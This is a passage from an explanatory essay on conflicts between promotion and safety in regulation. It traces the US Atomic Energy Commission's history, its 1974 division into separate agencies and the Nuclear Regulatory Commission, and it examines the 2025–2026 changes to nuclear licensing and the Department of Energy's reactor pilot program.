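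He also emphasizes the politicians who oversaw the agency. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress nearly abolished it a little over a decade after its creation. A 1995 law then encouraged deepwater drilling by reducing royalties, and the money from the agency's leasing helped secure its future. Members of Congress generally praised the agency until the spill. A separate safety regulator would have answered to the same Congress, so separation might have changed less than reformers hoped.

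The combined structure may still be partly to blame for lax oversight, since a separate regulator's survival would not have depended on selling leases. Carrigan's history makes it unlikely that the structure was the only cause, but it cannot show how a separate regulator would have behaved.

### Public and private facilities under the same law

Carrigan's comparison concerns what a regulator does besides regulating. A related conflict arises when the government owns the regulated facility. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, a 2016 paper by Konisky and Teodoro, compared publicly and privately owned facilities that provide similar services under the same environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

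Their estimates adjust for factors such as the facility's size, earlier violations and state, and the income of the surrounding county. The penalty figures cover only facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious ("high-priority") air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
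| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement against a water utility | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages can make the differences seem larger than they are. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised that figure by about one percentage point. Among water utilities, public ownership added one health violation a year for every 50 utilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that must report under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggest this was because the facilities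 varied so much.

The evidence of more lenient punishment is weaker still, because only the result for financial penalties is statistically significant. The water result is too uncertain to add much support. Konisky and Teodoro count it anyway because their data cover nearly every utility rather than a small sample, but even a complete record reflects some chance events.

Their explanation for the pattern is that a facility complies if doing so costs less than the penalties and other losses it can expect from a violation. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility may need elected officials to approve higher rates, which voters dislike. A violation also tends to hurt a public facility less, since it has no shareholders to lose and is more likely to win relief from courts or legislators.

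The regulator also has reasons to hesitate before penalizing a public utility. If it imposes a fine, the money comes from the people it is supposed to protect. It may sympathize with the utility's managers as fellow public servants, and it has to expect that legislators will overturn the penalty. It usually cannot threaten closure either. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting.

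### Can the government regulate itself?

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal examined what happens when one government agency has to change the behavior of another. According to Konisky and Teodoro's summary, Wilson and Rachal argued that agencies can easily escape regulation with the help of allies in legislatures, courts and interest groups. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." People who wanted more regulation might therefore have to let private companies run services.

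The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, is the most frequently studied example. It resisted environmental laws that hindered its Tellico Dam, including the Endangered Species Act, and lost a series of administrative and court decisions. Congress then exempted the dam. The kind of veto that later worked against the Forest Service can therefore fail if the restrained agency persuades the legislature to remove it.

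The later figures support Wilson and Rachal's argument but don't justify all of its pessimism. Most public facilities complied with the air rules in any given year, and their chance of a fine was only 20 percent lower. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization. He pointed out that privatization can reduce accountability, and that governments could instead give public facilities stronger incentives and more help to comply.

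The figures also come mostly from local government. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local bodies and 15 to the federal government. When Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government, federal facilities also had higher violation rates, but the results on punishment were mixed. A national regulator trying to penalize a nationally owned reactor or weapons plant may face much stronger opposition than one fining a city waterworks. Their theory would predict a larger gap in such cases, because the operator has more powerful allies and the state cannot easily replace it. But neither they nor Carrigan tested a military technology separately, and secrecy about violations would make such a comparison difficult.

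Their theory also implies that penalties should have less effect on public facilities than on private ones, but Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found the reverse under a third law, the Clean Water Act. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a University of Kansas summary of their work, describes monthly records from 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Government facilities tended to commit fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them. Earnhart and Jacobson found no significant effect on private facilities.

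Other results also differed from Konisky and Teodoro's. City sewage plants, which made up three-quarters of the government group, exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities but reported more diligently. Regulators also took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators. The difference between public and private facilities therefore seems to depend on the law and the type of facility.

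Penalties may not explain all of the apparent deterrence. Earnhart and Jacobson think forces outside managers' control affect violations at sewage plants. If some of those forces are temporary, violations would fall after a bad period even without a penalty. But Earnhart and Jacobson also suggest that public managers may respond to pressures other than money. If so, the main obstacle to regulating public facilities may be getting regulators to impose penalties.

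## The US Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

Historians later had full access to the internal papers of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so readers can study how its officials weighed one aim against another in particular cases. Ratings and violation records are less useful for this because they measure how agencies perform on average. The historians worked for the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory staff, though they wrote that it placed no restrictions on them.

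### Weapons, industry and safety

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic bomb project. The law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors and treated civilian uses as a secondary goal. Five commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, decided policy by majority vote, and a general manager ran daily operations. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, oversaw the agency, and Congress usually passed what the committee recommended.

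The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them. The AEC now had to encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from it, while still making weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) adds that military programs took the largest share of the AEC's budget for two decades.

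The 1954 Act ranked national defense above its other aims, calling it the paramount objective. A license required adequate protection of public health and safety, and the commissioners had to decide what was adequate. In 1956 the legal scholar John Palfrey, who later became a commissioner, wrote that Congress had tried to have its cake and eat it too.

### The permit for the Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a company led by the president of Detroit Edison, an electric utility, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 29 miles from Detroit. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The AEC had already accepted the project into a program that encouraged private companies to try new designs.

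The AEC's own experience with breeders came from a small experimental reactor in Idaho. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how part of the reactor's core melted during an experiment in November 1955. The scientists had known this might happen, but the operator misunderstood an order and began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The chief scientist then triggered the fast one himself, and the whole incident took less than two seconds. More worryingly, tests had shown that under some conditions a rise in temperature sped up the nuclear reaction, which made the reactor harder to control. Nobody could yet rule out the same behavior in the much larger Fermi reactor.

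The AEC took advice on such questions from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In June 1956 the panel unanimously advised that there was too little information to assure that the reactor could operate at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that existing research would settle the matter before the company planned to start the reactor, so it called for a larger program of experiments. One member, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, explained to AEC staff that the panel's duty was to take the most cautious view. The commissioners could then choose what probability of an accident to accept, given the program's national importance.

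The AEC's licensing staff agreed that information was missing. But they expected the company and the AEC to solve the problems during construction, before the company needed a second license to operate the reactor, and recommended a construction permit. The commissioners approved it in August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety. But he thought that the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting "might delay a very important program."

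The panel's doubts became public through a budget hearing. In late June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the reactor's groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Thomas Murray, the commissioner who later voted no, read out the panel's conclusions to support a request for research money. The Joint Committee then asked for the full letter. The AEC offered it only with a request to keep it confidential, and the committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. It argued that its staff and advisers would lose their independence if their advice became public, but the head of the licensing division had already given the company a copy. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

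This is fairly good evidence that the second mission affected a decision. The commissioners departed from their experts' advice in a way that favored promotion, and Vance cited the program's importance as a reason. But the panel's chairman told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against them, because it had tied the permit to further experiments. The critics also had other motives. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors instead of leaving the work to private utilities, and an election was approaching.

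Three labor unions challenged the permit. In 1960, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling 7–2 in 1961, allowing companies to build while safety questions remained open. In his dissent, Justice William Douglas objected that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." A regulator that allows construction first can still require safety tests, but it gets the results after refusing a license has become much more expensive.

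The reactor started up in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the core melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. Brooks had warned in 1956 that new reactor designs were likely to produce surprises, often in details that seemed trivial. The accident supports his warning, but it doesn't prove the permit was a mistake, because the staff had relied partly on the containment building to protect the public if fuel melted.

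### Separating the regulators inside the agency

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, and Representative Chet Holifield, another member, responded to the permit by proposing to split the AEC. In 1957 Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and made the safeguards panel's reports public. The Joint Committee's staff considered a separate regulator in a study but found strong arguments against one while the industry was so young.

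Until 1957 a single AEC division handled all civilian uses of nuclear energy, including both licensing and help for industry. The AEC then replaced it with a division that dealt only with licensing and regulation. Mazuzan and Walker show that officials considered having the new division report directly to the commissioners, but decided against it because the commissioners would have to coordinate two organizations with duplicate support staff. The regulators therefore still reported to the general manager, who was also responsible for developing reactors. In 1959 the AEC put another official between the regulators and the general manager.

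In 1961 the AEC removed its regulatory staff from the general manager's control. A director of regulation now reported directly to the commissioners, while the general manager kept responsibility for weapons and for promoting nuclear power. From 1962, three-member boards that included outside technical experts conducted licensing hearings.

In the law review article *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Gross (1976) explains why separating the Commission's staffs did not satisfy critics. Many accepted that the staffs were separate, but the same five commissioners still had final control over both. The commissioners also had close professional and personal ties to nuclear scientists. Citizens who opposed a reactor complained that by the time of the hearing, the staff had already spent about a year settling problems with the company and so tended to side with it.

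The critics' stronger objection was that the AEC's regulators depended on others for much of their safety research. The division that developed reactors controlled most of the agency's research money, so promoters could still decide which hazards to study. Critics also pointed out that the AEC rarely refused a license, but that is weak evidence of bias, since the staff may have made companies fix faults before the hearing.

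### The dispute over low doses of radiation

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California that the AEC funded. The AEC had asked Gofman to set up a program there on the biological effects of radiation. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin disputed the claim and estimated that the number was at most about 4,000. AEC officials welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but urged Tamplin to publish it without his own estimate, which he refused to do.

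That October, Gofman and Tamplin turned to the radiation limits for the general public. Federal guidance allowed an average of 0.17 rem a year from sources other than medicine and nature, somewhat more than an American typically received from nature. They calculated that if everyone in the country received that dose, it would cause about 17,000 extra cancer cases a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They wanted the limit cut by 90 percent.

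Their calculation assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so that a tenth of the radiation causes a tenth of the cancers. Their evidence came mostly from people who had received much higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. The AEC objected to this assumption, though experts on radiation protection already used it as a cautious rule. The agency also argued that nuclear plants could never expose the whole population to the limit, because only people close to a plant would receive even a small part of it. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry did not need such a high limit, the government had no reason to allow it.

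In 1970 the AEC began requiring plants to keep their radioactive releases as low as practicable. The next year it proposed design targets roughly a hundred times stricter than its existing limits. The AEC did not accept the two scientists' estimates, and it had also faced pressure from Minnesota, which tried to impose much tighter limits on a plant there. This makes it hard to separate the scientists' influence on the change from the state's.

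A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the evidence in 1972. Its best estimate was about 6,000 extra cancer deaths a year if everyone received the maximum permitted radiation dose, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000. That was well below Gofman and Tamplin's figure, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high.

The AEC had some good arguments, and it had not set the limit alone. Its attempt to keep Tamplin's estimate out of his article is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest, because the AEC had conducted the weapons tests in question. Livermore later cut much of Tamplin's staff. He and Gofman called this retaliation, which the laboratory denied. Whatever the reason, other scientists who depended on AEC money could see that criticism might be risky.

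### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the nuclear reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt. In small reactors, designers could count on the containment building to hold in the radiation even if the fuel melted. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors so large that melted fuel might break through the building, which made public safety depend much more on the emergency system.

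Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system on a full-size reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested a small model with an electrically heated core, and most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the computer programs that companies used to show that the systems would work.

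In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules based on improved versions of those programs. The rules required calculations showing that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised that the predictions were not reliable enough to support licensing decisions. The AEC issued the rules anyway and did not publish their objections.

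The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, and other opponents began raising the issue at hearings on individual plants. The AEC responded with a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ended in July 1973 after about six months of sessions. The opponents obtained internal documents and questioned the AEC's own experts. Several scientists from its Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories testified that they also had doubts. The hearing also drew attention to Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development and therefore most safety research. Critics said he had favored the breeder program over safety work on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were building.

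The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and required more cautious calculations. The AEC continued to license reactors, although some opponents had wanted it to stop. By the time the rules were issued, the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw had resigned.

In tests that began in 1978 at a small research reactor in Idaho, emergency cooling worked better than was assumed in the rules. The AEC's confidence was largely justified, but it had licensed reactors without that evidence. Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to the problem of the test that nobody orders, because the people responsible for promoting reactors also controlled the money for finding their faults. Even before Congress divided the agency, the hearing helped correct the problem by giving outsiders access to documents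 and witnesses.

### The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974

These disputes made the AEC's dual mandate notorious, but the law that ended it was mainly about energy research. In 1971 President Richard Nixon proposed a large department of natural resources. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the department would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's energy research. The AEC would have kept both its development work and its regulators.

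The Nixon administration first proposed breaking up the AEC in June 1973. It wanted a single agency for research into all kinds of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were an obvious base for it. It would have been odd for an agency responsible for coal, solar and nuclear research to also license the nuclear industry, so the plan put the regulators in a separate commission. In November, as an energy shortage worsened, Nixon asked Congress to pass this part of his plan without waiting for the rest.

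In its report, the Senate Committee on Government Operations put consolidating energy research first, to make the country self-sufficient in energy, and better regulation of nuclear power second. It described separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose" and a response to growing criticism. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of papers advising President Gerald Ford to sign the bill, includes a budget office memo that gave the separation more weight, calling it one of the bill's three major purposes and a reform that many groups had long wanted.

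The bill's supporters had different reasons for backing it. The committee heard from the budget office, utilities, the coal industry and a reactor manufacturer, as well as environmental groups and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The AEC recommended that Ford sign the bill. Holifield, who had called for a split in 1956, sponsored it in the House. Safety critics had been asking for separation for nearly twenty years, and they got it when the administration wanted to reorganize the AEC for another reason. But their criticism probably helped determine what happened to the regulators, since the 1971 plan had left them inside the AEC.

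Ford signed the Act in October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened in January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration received the laboratories, reactor development and the weapons complex, where the state continued to regulate itself. It also took over energy research from other parts of the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received licensing, inspection and the AEC's regulatory staff. The budget office expected the research agency to have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees in its first year, compared with $140 million and 1,900 employees for the NRC. These figures are of little use in judging whether the NRC had enough money, since building weapons and reactors costs far more than regulating them.

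The Act also gave the NRC its own office for safety research, which corrected the weakness that the cooling hearings had exposed. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee, which had both promoted and overseen nuclear power. That October the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) ends its history of the breakup in the early 1980s, when the NRC and the department both survived attempts to dismantle them.

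### Three Mile Island and the new regulator

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

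In October 1979, the Kemeny Commission reported evidence that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC after the split. The commission thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety and was reluctant to apply new standards to plants that already had licenses. It concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes.

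They also found problems that had little to do with promotion. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had made the same mistake without serious damage. The NRC knew about this but did not give other plants a clear warning. It had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the subject of the 1972 hearings, and paid too little attention to small leaks and operator training. The AEC's critics had also concentrated on large breaks, so the NRC could have made this mistake without being biased toward industry.

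Another reason the accident is a poor test of separation is that the NRC was only four years old, which was probably too little time for new legal duties to change how experienced officials thought. The AEC had approved construction of the damaged reactor in 1969, and the NRC, with largely the same staff as the AEC, licensed it to operate in 1978. The NRC's first chairman had been an AEC commissioner.

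The NRC had already shown some signs of independence. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary of an AEC-commissioned study that had made reactor accidents look extremely unlikely. Two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in calculating whether their pipes could survive an earthquake. An agency that also had a duty to promote nuclear power might have done the same, but it would have had more reason not to.

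The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator in the executive branch, because it thought the agency lacked clear leadership. It did not suggest giving promotion back to the regulator. Carter and Congress kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power in 1980. A single administrator might have managed the staff better, but would have been more exposed to pressure from a president who wanted reactors built quickly.

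### The complaint of excessive caution

Supporters of nuclear power have made nearly the opposite complaint. According to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, many observers see the end of the AEC as a major turning point in the development of nuclear power. The argument is that people blame the NRC if a reactor has an accident but give it no credit for the electricity reactors produce, so its officials have little reason to worry about the cost of another study or required change.

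After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year and ordered many changes to equipment and training. Utilities with half-built plants had to redo finished work while paying interest on large loans, and some reactors took well over a decade to complete. This is the best evidence for the complaint, although any regulator would probably have made major changes after half a reactor core had melted.

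Construction costs were already rising steeply under the AEC, which suggests that the separation did not cause the industry's decline. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Regulation was not the main cause of reactor delays in the AEC's last years. Gross cites a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 reactors due to begin operating in 1973. Poor labor productivity had delayed them by a combined 84 months, late equipment deliveries by 68, and legal challenges by nine. The survey covers the period before the split, so it cannot show whether the NRC later caused longer delays, and it does not count the cost of building to stricter standards.

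The NRC must also generally consider costs when it wants a licensed plant to go beyond adequate protection. Under a rule it adopted in the 1980s, it has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the expense. The rule protects existing plants better than new designs. If a company never applies because it expects a long and expensive review, the NRC has no case in which to weigh the electricity the public loses. That concern is behind the presidential orders that have pressed the NRC since 2025 to license reactors faster.

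## Pressure on a separate regulator: US nuclear licensing in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has had no duty to promote reactors since Congress divided the AEC. But it still depends on the president, who appoints its members, and Congress, which sets its budget. By 2024 both wanted many more reactors, and over the next two years they changed the agency's mission, timetable, membership and staffing. The administration also set up a way to approve some reactors without the NRC.

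### Mission and deadlines

Congress acted first, passing the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. The commissioners adopted a new statement in January 2025. They kept the protection of public health and safety at the start, but added that the agency does this by enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

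Speed is now a second goal for the NRC, and it is easier to measure than safety. The agency still has no duty to get reactors built, so this is not a dual mandate.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump added deadlines to that goal with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application for a new reactor and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. Fee caps are meant to enforce the deadlines. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and once a review reaches the cap, it can no longer bill the company for further questions. Trump also ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and, as part of that, to reconsider the assumption that radiation risk is proportional to dose, which Gofman and Tamplin had used against the AEC.

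The deadlines are a large change. The NRC took almost 42 months to review a design from the company NuScale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Some of that time probably went to questions that didn't improve safety, and a deadline does no harm if reviewers drop only those. But they have to choose which questions to drop before they know the answers, so they could drop one that would have revealed a safety problem.

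A deadline can therefore affect safety even if nobody relaxes a standard. In the reactor example with invented numbers, a regulator that counts benefits double values the test at 12 and gives up 5 to run it, so it will license the reactor untested if the penalty for missing a deadline exceeds 7. An unbiased regulator values the test at 42, so it would skip the test only if the penalty exceeded 37.

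### The firing of Christopher Hanson

On June 13, 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January. Hanson's term ran until 2029. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. A White House spokeswoman said organizations are more effective when their leaders row in the same direction.

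Presidents had always been able to shape the commission despite its fixed terms. Commissioners serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, so a president can normally fill most of the seats within four years. The president also designates one commissioner as chair and can change that choice at any time. The limit on removal was meant only to stop a president from dismissing a commissioner over a vote.

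The Supreme Court has since removed most of the legal basis for that limit. In March 2025 Trump had also fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed their removal only on the same three grounds, and the Court had upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the firings were lawful and the restriction unconstitutional. The 1935 decision now protects only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power," according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

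The case concerned the FTC, but the NRC almost certainly falls outside the exception too. It issues licenses, writes binding rules and fines companies that break them, and that work is hard to describe as anything but executive.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power, so that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials' actions. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor calling the decision "grievously wrong." In a separate case, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job while her lawsuit continued, which left the central bank's protection in place for now.

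Roberts's argument is somewhat persuasive when a regulator's delays burden the public. It is weaker for rare accidents, because a president who presses for quick approvals will probably have left office before any of the reactors approved this way fails.

A fixed term now mainly limits how long a commissioner can serve. A president still needs the Senate to confirm a replacement, and the NRC needs three commissioners to conduct business, so firing several at once could stop the licensing that the president wants. The limit of three commissioners from one party offers little protection if the president can fire the others and leave their seats empty. After the 2025 firings, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. Safeguards that don't depend on tenure, such as published reasons, public hearings and court review, therefore matter more.

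It is difficult to tell whether Hanson's removal has changed any decision. Nobody has shown that a particular vote would have gone the other way without it, and the commissioners most worried about their jobs would have reason not to say so. Commissioner Bradley Crowell still criticized the agency's loss of experienced staff in front of a congressional committee in May 2026, though that was a month before the Court's decision.

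### Staff and inspection hours

Crowell told the committee that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. Departures are above normal, and a White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

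Executive Order 14300 called for staff cuts but allowed teams that license new reactors to grow. A manager who follows the order will move people from work without a deadline to work that has one, as the multitask model predicts.

Inspection of existing plants is the obvious place to save because the order directed the NRC to revise its inspection program to reduce unnecessary burdens, and cutting hours attracts less attention than approving a doubtful design. Cutting inspection hours can also make plants look safer. If inspectors found one violation for every 100 hours at a plant, reducing their time there from 2,000 hours a year to 1,200 would lower the number of violations found from 20 to 12, even if the plant had not changed.

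Fewer inspection hours may still be reasonable at plants with long records of good performance. To find out, the NRC could keep the old hours at a few randomly chosen plants and compare what inspectors find there with what they find elsewhere.

The NRC is also using less outside advice. In November 2026 it narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The committee warned the AEC about the Fermi reactor in 1956.

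### Approval without the NRC

The Department of Energy kept the power to regulate its own reactors when the NRC opened in 1975. For decades it used that power for a handful of research and weapons-related reactors on government land. In Executive Order 14301, also from May 2025, Trump told the department to approve at least three reactors in a new pilot program, with the goal of having all three reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

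That August the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for the Reactor Pilot Program. The companies pay all the costs. Their test reactors need the department's authorization, a five-step process, instead of an NRC license, even on private land.

1. The company and the department sign a partnership agreement.
2. They sign a nuclear safety design agreement, which sets out how the design will approach safety.
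3. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis, which covers the accidents that could happen and the equipment meant to prevent or contain them. The department reviews and approves it.
4. The company submits a final version for the completed design, which also needs approval.
5. The department carries out a readiness review of the reactor before startup. In the case of Oklo, one of the companies, passing this review cleared the way for fuel loading, testing and operation, as World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reports.

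Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, one more than Trump had asked for, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Only three came from the pilot program. The other, Unity, was part of a successor program called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The dates and power levels below come from *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a set of slides by Theodore Garrish, the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy.

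| Reactor and company | Preliminary analysis approved | Final analysis approved | Critical | Heat output in tests by July 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | January 2026 | April 2026 | June 4 | Under 100 watts |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | February 2026 | April 23 | June 18 | 100,000 watts |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | May 22 | June 11 | June 30 | Under 1 watt |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | March 3 | April 30 | July 4 | Under 10 watts |

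Oklo started a fifth reactor, Groves, in Texas on August 5, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). In late November, Freedom Bunker still counted five startups under the department's two schemes, with two more private reactors close to startup.

Unity achieved a chain reaction 39 days after approval of its preliminary analysis. The test used conventional uranium fuel in an existing laboratory building and produced less than a watt, so there was much less to review than in a power reactor.

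Aalo said it reached criticality eight months after breaking ground, so it must have started work about four months before the department approved its preliminary analysis. Early site work is not necessarily unsafe, but Justice Douglas's objection in the Fermi case applies here, because each month of building makes a refusal more expensive. Refusal would also have put the president's deadline at risk.

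The department that reviewed these reactors had also been told to get them built. At a meeting with the industry in June 2025, one of its lawyers, Seth Cohen, said the department's job was "to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that about 30 of the department's experts carried out the reviews with about a dozen on loan from the NRC. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, and the team's members reported directly to the energy secretary, Chris Wright. The department told NPR that these teams had no authority over safety reviewers. Even if that is true, a reviewer who delayed an application would know that the secretary was likely to hear about it.

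### The rewritten orders

The department's reactor rules are partly federal regulations and partly internal directives called orders. It has to publish a proposal and take comments to change a regulation, but it can change an order internally without a comment period. In the past, it did make its orders public in a database.

During the fall and winter of 2025, officials rewrote the orders for the new reactors. NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new versions, which the department had shared with the companies but not with the public. NPR calculated that the department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals. The department told NPR that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort," but the copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" on their covers. NPR revealed the orders in January 2026, and the department published them about a month later.

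Some of the cuts removed repetition, and others changed what a company has to do.

- The old orders required operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. This principle, known as ALARA, descends from the rule the AEC adopted in 1970, and the new orders omit it.
- Each critical safety system no longer needs an engineer with personal responsibility for understanding it.
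- Seven security directives of more than 500 pages became one order of 23 pages. It leaves out detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills, and limits on guards' working hours.
- The old rules prohibited discharges of radioactive material into sewers that the federal government doesn't own, with a few exceptions. The new ones state that companies should avoid such discharges.
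- Workers can receive a higher dose of radiation before the department has to open an accident investigation.

The last change affects what anyone can later learn about the program, since a higher threshold means fewer investigations for the same exposures.

Wright approved ending ALARA in a January 2026 memo, partly to reduce the economic burden on nuclear energy. Officials had begun removing it from the orders as early as August 2025. The department nevertheless told NPR that "the ALARA standards have not changed."

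The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) defends the new process as more direct. It says the department cut the steps before construction from 17 to 11 and removed more than 900 of over 1,500 pages. It argues that the rules should set safety standards and let developers decide how to meet them, and it cites fitness tests for security guards as an example of needless detail. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under Biden, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering because regulators had sometimes applied it too strictly. But she wanted a public discussion before the department loosened its environmental rules.

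Hanson doubted that the cuts would save time, because detailed rules tell companies how to comply. For example, Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said a company that follows the looser order on sewers could break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

The rewriting is good evidence that a second aim affected the choice of standards. The changes NPR described mostly reduced the burden on companies, and the department consulted those companies first and cited cost and speed among its reasons. This does not prove that the new standards are too low, since the old ones may have been stricter than necessary. But outside experts could not check whether they were until the department had started using the new rules.

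### Reusing government approvals

A company that wants to sell electricity from its reactor still needs an NRC license. Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to create a faster path for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, and to focus on new risks instead of "revisiting risks that have already been addressed." The NRC proposed a rule in April 2026 and issued the final version on October 22. Companies could use it from November 25.

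Under the rule, an applicant can submit analyses and test data from a reactor that either department authorized. It must show how they meet the NRC's requirements and account for any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The NRC can then adjust how deeply it reviews each subject. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, put the target at about 18 months for a new design and 12 for a repeat.

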